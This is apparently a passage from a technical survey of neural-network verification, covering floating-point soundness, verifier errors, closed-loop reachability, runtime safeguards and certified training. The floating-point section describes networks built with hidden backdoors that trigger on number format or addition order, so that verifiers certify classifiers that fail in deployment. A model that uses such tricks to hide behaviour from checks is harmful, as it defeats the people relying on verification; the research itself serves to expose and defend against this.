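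With an image generator, the inputs are a few meaningful parameters instead of individual pixels. Fog or rain could be represented the same way, as parameters of a generator or a physical model. The proof then covers the images that the generator produces, and someone must still show by measurement that they resemble what the camera records.

The same difficulty arises with language. To test sentence classifiers, the safeNLP benchmark rewords a sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, converts each version into 30 numbers and takes the smallest box that contains them all. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

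ACAS Xu was easier to specify, because engineers can reason directly about its five inputs. Even so, the team later dropped one of the properties. No verifier can determine whether a specification is the right one.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs treat a network's weights and sums as real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. It rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. In the common 64-bit format, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 rounds back to 2<sup>53</sup>, while 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and on parallel hardware it can vary from run to run.

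Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounds computed with one order of operations can fail to contain the result computed with another, even for a plain sum. To exploit this, they built five digit classifiers, each with an extra neuron whose output depended on the number format or the order of addition. For example, a neuron that computes 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Under the chosen conditions, the neuron activated a backdoor that made nearly every answer wrong. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on a GPU, went from 0.11% to 98.11% when they processed ten images at a time instead of one.

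The team ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images as robust. No configuration passed when the number format triggered the backdoor. On the three networks with backdoors triggered by the order of addition, all ten configurations passed on the easiest, four on the next and none on the hardest. The failures included β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the competition winner. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments the team tried, so the failure on that network remains theoretical for now.

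These networks show what someone who controls the weights can hide from a verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines ordinary networks. It studies a fast, incomplete method that computes L, a limit on how quickly the gap between the top score and any other score can change as the input moves. If the gap at an image is larger than L × ε, no image within distance ε can get a different label. (This is straight-line distance, not a per-pixel limit.) Tobler and colleagues had written such a certifier and formally verified its code, assuming that the network uses real arithmetic.

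Murray found that rounding errors made some certificates false for three normally trained networks, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances normally used for these networks, a search of the certified test images found no such cases. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. These steps almost cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search showed that 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, it found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed other false certificates.

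The remedy is to require the gap to exceed L × ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within distance ε. Murray's certifier does this in milliseconds per input and rejects every certificate that the search had refuted. It certifies somewhat fewer inputs, with a small loss on every network tested except the photograph classifier. So far it covers only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes standard rounding, so it can't yet be applied to a pedestrian detector.

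Engineers can also commit to one hardware platform, number format and order of operations, and have the verifier use the same order. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds then hold for the sum the deployed network computes. Engineers would have to repeat the proof after any software update that changes the order.

For a normally trained network, Murray's results suggest that rounding is a small concern compared with the choice of inputs. Rounding deserves more attention when the weights come from an outside supplier or the network has very large internal values.

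### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can have bugs like any other program. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools received penalties for a wrong verdict or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. The published counts combine the two. The early-stage tool Agate had 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one each. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

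The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to stay exactly within those limits. The organisers then ran the network on it using a fixed software version. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline cases still depend on the software.

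A wrong "proved" verdict is detected only if someone finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks help detect such errors. One uses networks built from Boolean formulas with known answers, 50 with a counterexample and 50 without. All of SuperSimple's penalties and CORA's only penalty came from this benchmark. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. On its 60 instances, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and the winner, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, received its only penalty of the regular track. A low penalty count on other benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how few hidden counterexamples they contain.

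### Proofs that another program can check

An engineer can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof certificate aims to make a "proved" verdict checkable too. The verifier records its cases and the reasoning that settles each one, and a much simpler program checks the record, so the engineer has to trust the checker but not the verifier. For the worked example, the certificate would list the three cases and the inequalities that limit y to 2 in each. In the last case, y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2. The checker would confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that each inequality follows.

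The main drawback of certificates is their size. A proof that needed a million cases produces a certificate with about a million entries, which the verifier must store and the checker must work through. Better formats can shorten many certificates but probably not all. If every true property had a short certificate that was quick to check, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, and most researchers believe they are different. The competition does not yet require certificates, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

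Tobler and colleagues formally verified the certifier's own code, which removes the need for a separate record. This was feasible because their method is a short calculation. But the method is conservative because L must hold for all inputs at once, and Murray found its exact arithmetic prohibitively slow for large networks. The false certificates also show that verified code can give wrong results if its assumptions about the network's arithmetic are wrong. The proof assistant Rocq checked the mathematics behind Murray's faster certifier, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that implements it.

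### What an engineer can take from "proved"

| Aspect | What the verdict entails | What it leaves open | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The condition holds for every input in the stated set | Inputs outside the set, including most images the camera will take | Judgement |
| Condition | The outputs satisfy the stated condition | Whether the condition is the right one, for example whether it excludes ghost detections | Judgement |
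| Image generator, if used | The condition holds for every image it draws within the stated range | Whether real images resemble the drawn ones | Measurement |
| Arithmetic | The condition holds in the arithmetic that the verifier assumes, usually real numbers | Other number formats and orders of addition | Theorem, with measured examples |
| Verifier | The condition holds if the verifier made no mistake | Bugs in the verifier, or in the checker if there is a certificate | Measurement |
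| Retraining | The condition holds for the present weights | Whether it holds for new weights, and whether a verifier can finish on them | Theorem for the worst case, measurement for a given network |
| Whole system | Each single output satisfies the condition | What happens as the car acts on a series of outputs | Requires separate evidence about the system |

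## Proofs and safeguards for systems that contain a network

A network can cause harm only through what the rest of the system does with its outputs, so safety is a property of the whole system. One wrong output may be harmless, as when a car's tracker fills in an object that the network missed in one frame. But a series of outputs that each look acceptable can end in an accident. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and a network estimates that it is heading straight when it is 2° off. A test on single images might well accept this error. But the aircraft drifts 17 cm sideways every second, and if nothing corrects its course, it is 8 m from the centreline after 46 seconds.

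Engineers can try to prove that the network and the machine it controls stay safe together. They can also add a simple safeguard that overrides the network when necessary.

### From a proof about a network to a proof about a system

A controller and the thing it controls form a closed-loop system. The controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state determines the controller's next input. With an equation for the machine, engineers can sometimes extend a proof about the network to the whole loop in one line. Let x(k) be a car's distance from the middle of its lane at step k, scaled so that the safe range is −1 to 1, and suppose that

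x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.1N(x(k)),

where N is the network. A verifier has proved that |N(x)| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. If the car is in the safe range now, then |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it is still in the safe range at the next step. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves the range. The bound even tightens, from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.3 and on towards 0.2.

The proof about the network would not have been enough by itself. If the equation had 0.95 in place of 0.5, the same bound on N would allow x(k+1) to reach 1.05, outside the safe range. The equation must also describe the real car, which engineers can establish only by measurement.

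A barrier certificate generalises this argument. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system can start.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x(k)) ≤ 0, then B(x(k+1)) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never cross to where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. Each condition concerns at most one step, so a long run is no harder to prove safe than a short one. Finding a suitable B is the difficult part.

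A barrier shows that the system never enters an unsafe state, but not that it settles at the target state. To prove that it settles, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. If the verifier can prove the stronger property |N(x)| ≤ |x|, then |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.6|x(k)|, so the distance |x| shrinks by at least 40% per step and is a Lyapunov function. The drone benchmark in the network verification competition requires a proof of this kind.

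### Reachability analysis

When nobody has found a certificate, engineers can compute which states the system might reach. Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and uses a network verifier to bound the controller's possible actions on that set. It then applies the machine's equation to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process up to a chosen time. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that time. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and computes which states could lead to them.

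The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes or zonotopes. This over-approximation keeps the method sound, but if an enclosure touches an unsafe state, the method cannot show whether the system is safe. The enclosures also tend to grow. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5N(x(k)), where x starts between −1 and 1 and the network happens to compute N(x) = x. The true value of x halves at every step. A tool that records only the ranges of x and N(x) must allow for x = 1 together with N(x) = −1, which gives 1.5. The next step starts from the range −1.5 to 1.5 and gives 2.25. After ten steps the enclosure extends to about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

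*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes several ways to limit this growth. A tool can split the starting set into smaller pieces. For the piece where x is between 0.9 and 1, the same calculation gives a next state between 0.4 and 0.55, close to the true range of 0.45 to 0.5. The tool can also analyse several steps together, which preserves the link between x and N(x) but takes more computation. A third option is to run the forward analysis part of the way and use backward analysis for the rest.

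### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems compares tools for this task every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, which covered four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA encloses states in a curved version of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear relaxation, and JuliaReach bounds it with zonotopes. Both enclose the machine's motion in polynomials with an error margin. immrax is based on interval analysis and has results for only five of the benchmarks.

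| Benchmark | State variables | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | All four tools proved it |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | At least two tools proved each |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Three tools proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance, eight cases | 3, plus the previous advice | Three proofs, five violations |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Three tools proved it, one found a violation under different timing |
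| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | One proof, one violation |
| Airplane | 12 | Three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Two tools proved it, one could not |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | At least two tools proved each |
| Cart-pole balancing | 4 | One proof, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool solved it |

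Counting each controller and case separately gives 23 problems. The tools settled 21 of them, with 14 proofs and seven violations.

The two hardest benchmarks have four state variables each, while the quadrotor has 12, so the number of state variables does not explain the failures. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension, or less than 3% of its volume.

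In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it nears its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grew uncontrollably, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting speeds half as large. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit being curved. There is also little margin, since in one corner of the starting set the craft is already within 2% of the limit.

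Even the quadrotor was hard to verify. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

The pendulum result shows that the specification should include timing. Three tools modeled the controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark intends, and proved the property. immrax, which can only model a controller that reacts continuously, found a run with the same network and pendulum that violates the property.

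*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which had five tools and the same benchmarks. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since then, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some benchmarks. The controllers are also small, with no more than about a thousand neurons each, and they all work from measured quantities such as positions and speeds, whereas a pedestrian detector works from images.

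### Adding a camera to the loop

Much of the research on cameras in closed loops uses a taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing developed an experimental version called TaxiNet, whose main requirement was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

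A proof requires a model of what the camera will see in each position. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. They joined the generator to the network, as in the competition's runway benchmark, then divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway and reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge with the nose pointing outwards. The proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

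*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) used reachability analysis to find starting states from which a simulated aircraft, steered by a neural network, left the runway while taxiing. It traced some of these failures to the camera's position on the right wing, because of which the view from the left of the centreline is not a mirror image of the view from the right.

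Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, found a similar asymmetry in TaxiNet. Across 11,108 images, the network recognised 96% of those in which the aircraft pointed left but only 52% of those in which it pointed right, and it classified 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing images as left-pointing. The team then replaced the camera and network with a table of these error rates, from which a program can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns by more than 35°. This method avoids modelling images, but it gives a probability instead of a proof and assumes no distribution shift.

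Akinwande and colleagues applied their methods to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. Its network estimates the distance from images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With a grayscale image generator, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells unresolved. The new procedure resolved them all, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. In some of those unsafe cells, the car may start too close and too fast for any controller to avoid the obstacle. The computation took 1,043 hours on a GPU, nearly all of it on cells that the earlier verifier had left unresolved. For colour images, with a better image model, the team has so far resolved 82% of the cells.

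Their results also show a conflict between accuracy and ease of proof. Within about ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a larger network based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers. The larger network's average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the smaller one. For both networks, the proof depends on the image model, which Akinwande and colleagues compared only with simulated images.

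### Safeguards that override the network

Runtime assurance can protect a system whose network has not been verified. In the usual design, called the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and hands control to a simple backup controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, all of which they can build with conventional methods.

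For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The monitor checks the gap every half-second, during which the car covers another 10 m. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control if the gap is more than 50 m and otherwise brakes fully. At a gap of 51 m the network stays in control, and at the next check at least 41 m remain, which is enough to stop.

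This argument holds for any network, however badly trained, as long as the network cannot push the speed above 20 m/s. If it could accelerate the car by 2 m/s² between checks, the threshold would have to rise to a little over 54 m. The threshold would also have to rise on a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², because the car would need 67 m to stop. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) applies a similar condition to a simulated vehicle and treats its safeguard as valid only while the assumed forces and mass match the vehicle's real ones.

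The guarantee also depends on how accurately the sensor measures the gap. If the sensor reads 15 m too high, the monitor brakes when the true gap is between 25 and 35 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 7 to 12 m/s. If the sensor misses the obstacle, the monitor never brakes. If engineers know that the reading is never more than 15 m too high, they can restore the guarantee by raising the threshold to 65 m, but the car will then brake more often in situations that the network would have handled safely.

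Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, demonstrated this kind of protection on a taxiing aircraft. Slides for the company's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) show a network trained only on afternoon images and then used at noon. Monitors slow or stop the aircraft when they predict that it will stray too far from the centreline. The design uses several different monitors, partly to avoid needless stops. According to Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the aircraft remained safe during the demonstration despite defects in the network. Because the defects were chosen, the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail in service.

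### Shields and what they cost

Before each step, a shield removes the actions that are too risky, and the learned controller chooses among the rest. Some shields instead replace a risky action after the controller has chosen it. The shield uses a model of the system to calculate, for each action, the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps after taking it. It allows the action if this probability is at most a limit λ.

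*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the probability that a system with such a shield becomes unsafe during a run. If the system starts in a safe state, always knows its true state and always has at least one allowed action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>n</sup>. With λ = 0.01, this bound is 1% for one step but 63% for 100 steps, so a limit that looks strict for a single action may guarantee little over a long run.

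Most experiments with shields use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava. With λ set to 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training, which its reward alone would not have revealed.

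*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested controllers that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The average result in the worst 1% of cases with a shield was better than the overall average without one. With little data, the shielded controllers were safe but earned a reward only just above zero. With plenty of data, they did as well as the unshielded ones.

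These shields depend on a model of the system and must be more cautious when that model is uncertain. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned the model during training in 21 configurations, with 100 runs of each. The resulting shields generally allowed less exploration than a shield built from the true model. In several environments, the reward dropped when the shield changed, then recovered as the controller adapted.

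How often a shield has to act also depends on the controller. In one simulated drone task in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a greedy controller failed with probability 0.24 without a shield, and a timid one with probability 0.014. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) applied the same shield to three controllers for simulated diabetes treatment. The part of the shield that enforces a treatment budget intervened on 14% of steps for one controller, and on 51% and 59% for the other two. Across all parts of the shield, however, the first controller had the highest intervention rate, 81%, because it was designed to operate at one of the permitted limits. A high intervention rate doesn't prove that the interventions were needless, so engineers also need to know what would have happened without them.

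For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 images, including many that the network had classified correctly. The network assigned the correct heading class to 76% of the accepted images, compared with 70% of all images, and the correct position class to 66%, compared with 62%. In their model of the whole system, the guard lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway.

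After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts only after a set number of consecutive rejections. With a limit of ten, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. But this calculation assumes that each image is independent of the others. If rejections cluster, as SMIRK's missed detections did, needless aborts could be far more common than the model predicts.

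Scarbro and colleagues directly measured the trade-off between failing and stopping. In their simulation, a small wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft, and a network sorted each image into one of five positions and one of three headings. They used images with known positions to work out how reliable the network's answers were. For each new image, the network output a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true one for 95%, 99% or 99.5% of images. The shield allowed an action only if it was safe for every state in the set.

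Larger sets made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck with no allowed action. At the 95% level, it could complete more of its runs than with a shield that relied only on the network's best guess. At higher levels, it completed fewer because it got stuck so often. The 95% applies to each image separately, so if errors were independent, all 30 sets in a 30-step run would contain the true state only 21% of the time.

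### Safeguards that rely on perception

A monitor that relies on a camera network inherits the network's errors, so the safeguards in these examples may only move the problem from control into perception. Even so, the remaining problem is smaller. Engineers can state exactly, and test by measurement, whether the measured gap ever exceeds the true gap by more than 15 m, which they cannot do for whether the network drives safely. There are three main ways to reduce the remaining dependence on perception.

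**Diverse sensors.** If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Heavy rain could impair both, however, so their failures may not be independent. Engineers must also decide what happens when the sensors disagree. SMIRK brakes only if both detect an obstacle, which reduces ghost braking but means that a miss by either sensor prevents braking. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle would miss fewer obstacles but cause more ghost braking. For taxiing, *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) proposes cameras as a backup for finding the aircraft's position on the airport. According to the paper, no earlier vision-based taxiing system gave an absolute position with a stated uncertainty. A monitor would need the position and its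 uncertainty to judge whether the camera and another positioning system really disagree.

A system with a **conservative fallback** takes a safe action whenever it is uncertain. A taxiing aircraft, for example, can stop and wait. Stopping is riskier for a car, because sudden braking can cause a crash, and impossible for an aircraft in flight. The fallback also depends on a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, such as SMIRK's, to detect when the system is uncertain.

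**Bounds on perception error.** In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the estimated state as the true state plus an error of limited size, and check that the system stays safe under the worst possible sequence of errors. Engineers can always choose a limit large enough to cover every error, but the analysis may then fail to prove anything. Researchers have also extended barrier certificates to allow for measurement error, but Lin and colleagues point out that a suitable barrier may not exist when the error is large.

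Error bounds work best for a quantity that can always be measured, such as the distance to a centreline. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it gives no distance estimate whose error could be bounded. For misses like this, engineers need evidence of how often they happen and how many frames in a row they last.

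## Training and building models so that they can be verified

A verifier cannot change the network it checks. If the network's bounds are loose, the verifier may run out of time, and if the network breaks a rule, someone has to retrain it. Developers can avoid some of these problems by planning for verification before training, then training the network so that its bounds are tight or so that it tends to follow a stated rule. They then have to preserve the meaning of both the rule and the network as files pass from the training software to the verifier and on to the machine that runs the network.

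### Training on a worst-case bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the loss for every input in a box around each example, whereas ordinary training uses only the loss on the example itself.

In a classifier with two labels, the margin m is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other, and a common loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). If the margin on one training image is 3, the loss is 0.05. An attack searches the box around the image and finds an altered version with a margin of 1, for a loss of 0.31. Interval bounds show only that the margin never falls below −2, which corresponds to a loss of 2.13. The true worst-case loss is therefore between 0.31 and 2.13. Adversarial training lowers the loss found by the attack, while certified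 training lowers the upper bound on the loss. Once the lower bound on the margin rises above zero, the network is provably robust at that image.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the main losses in use. With L for the ordinary loss, L<sub>attack</sub> for the loss at the worst input an attack can find, and L<sub>bound</sub> for the loss computed from interval bounds, they are:

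- **Interval-bound training:** κL + (1 − κ)L<sub>bound</sub>. In its original form, κ falls from 1 to 0 during training while the box grows to its full size, because training on the full bound from the start is unstable.
- **MTL-IBP:** αL<sub>bound</sub> + (1 − α)L<sub>attack</sub>. With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.49.
- **SABR:** the interval-bound loss on a smaller box, centred on an input that an attack has found.

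SABR's smaller box leaves out part of the full one, so a low SABR loss does not prove that the network is robust across the full box. A low MTL-IBP loss does not prove this either, because that loss comes mostly from an attack. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with tighter bounds can, surprisingly, produce worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bound, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With intervals, the loosest kind, they could prove robustness for 86.8% of test images, compared with 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for a zonotope method. A hybrid method that is provably tighter than intervals on any fixed network reached 83.7%. If training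 always found the best possible weights, the hybrid could not have done worse than intervals, so the problem must be in the search for good weights.

Training searches for good weights by following the slope of the loss, and some tight bounds make the loss jump. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, CROWN needs a line below the ReLU's graph. The version that Jovanović and colleagues tested uses the flat line 0 if −l is at least u, and the line z otherwise. Suppose l = −1 and a tiny change in a weight moves u from 0.999 to 1.001. At z = −1, the lower line drops from 0 to −1. The slope of the loss before the jump doesn't reflect this drop. Interval bounds on the same ReLU run from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u), and both ends move gradually with the weights. The zonotope method has no such jumps, but its loss depends on the weights in a more complicated way, which also makes good weights harder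 to find.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps in the loss. The leading methods still use interval bounds.

### What certified training costs

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means each pixel value can change by up to two of its 256 levels. Before choosing the competition instances, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three columns of results below are from Ladner and colleagues. The last column gives the remaining correctly classified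 images, for which the verifier must have found a counterexample.

| Images and radius | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
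| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

At 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 60% of images on the wide network and 66% on the standard one. The two have almost the same share of counterexamples, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, so it may well be just as robust, only harder to verify. At 8/255 there are few timeouts, and the verifier found real counterexamples for about a fifth of all images, so a faster verifier would hardly help. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 830 hours of computing.

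Kaulen and colleagues write that networks with certified training are generally far less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 12 percentage points more than the standard network with certified training at 2/255 and 38 more than the one at 8/255. Many of those classifiers are also much larger, so certified training does not account for the whole gap. In return, certified training makes proofs possible for a large share of images. According to Jovanović and colleagues, that share usually stays low even after adversarial training.

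Part of the lost accuracy comes from robustness itself. A score that adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, can change by up to 0.24 if every value can change by 2/255, and by up to 0.96 if every value can change by 8/255. Small changes to the pixels can therefore easily alter the output of a network that recognises a cat from faint texture across the whole picture. Training for robustness makes the network rely on fewer and stronger cues, so it misclassifies some images that can only be identified from the faint ones.

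The rest of the loss of accuracy comes from the bounds. Intervals overestimate the range of the outputs, and keeping them narrow reduces the network's accuracy further. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem that networks with interval proofs can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so this loss is not inherent to interval analysis, but nobody knows how to find such networks by training.

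Developers use settings such as α to choose how much accuracy to give up. Earlier studies usually reported only one such choice per method. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials per method on each of their main benchmarks and traced the best available trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At small radii, SABR did best when they favoured ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the most proofs. At 8/255 the methods differed little, and plain interval-bound training was among the best for ordinary accuracy. An older method that combines CROWN with intervals gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from better tuning alone, so some of the reported progress between methods came from tuning.

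Most published figures are also too high because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for the final result. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings on held-out training images instead, every trade-off curve for CIFAR-10 became worse. Setting aside a fifth of the training images may explain some of the drop.

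These results make certified training hard to recommend for a pedestrian detector at present. The detector would miss more pedestrians in ordinary images in exchange for proofs about changes that a person can barely see. Certified training makes more sense where small disturbances are themselves the hazard, such as when an attacker can alter the input.

### Turning a rule into a loss

Robustness is one rule among many. In property-driven training, developers translate a logical rule into a loss that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. A typical translation works as follows:

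- "a ≤ b" becomes max(0, a − b).
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "P or Q" becomes their product.
- "For every input in X" becomes the largest loss that a search of X can find.

One ACAS Xu rule forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, so the loss for breaking the rule is max(0, b − c), where c is the score of "clear of conflict" and b is the lowest of the other scores. If a search finds a situation with c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the loss is 0.2, and the next training step changes the weights to raise c or lower b. Developers add this loss to the ordinary training loss, so the network learns from the rule as well as from examples.

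A loss of zero does not prove that the network obeys the rule, because the search may have missed a violation. Suppose the rule is f(x) ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1, and the network computes f(x) = 2 × ReLU(1 − 100|x − 0.3|). It is zero everywhere except in a narrow peak around x = 0.3, where it reaches 2. A search that follows the slope finds the peak only if it starts within 0.01 of it. A random start has a 2% chance of being that close. With five inputs and an equally narrow peak in each, the chance falls to about 3 in a billion. A verifier that splits the range into cases would find the violation.

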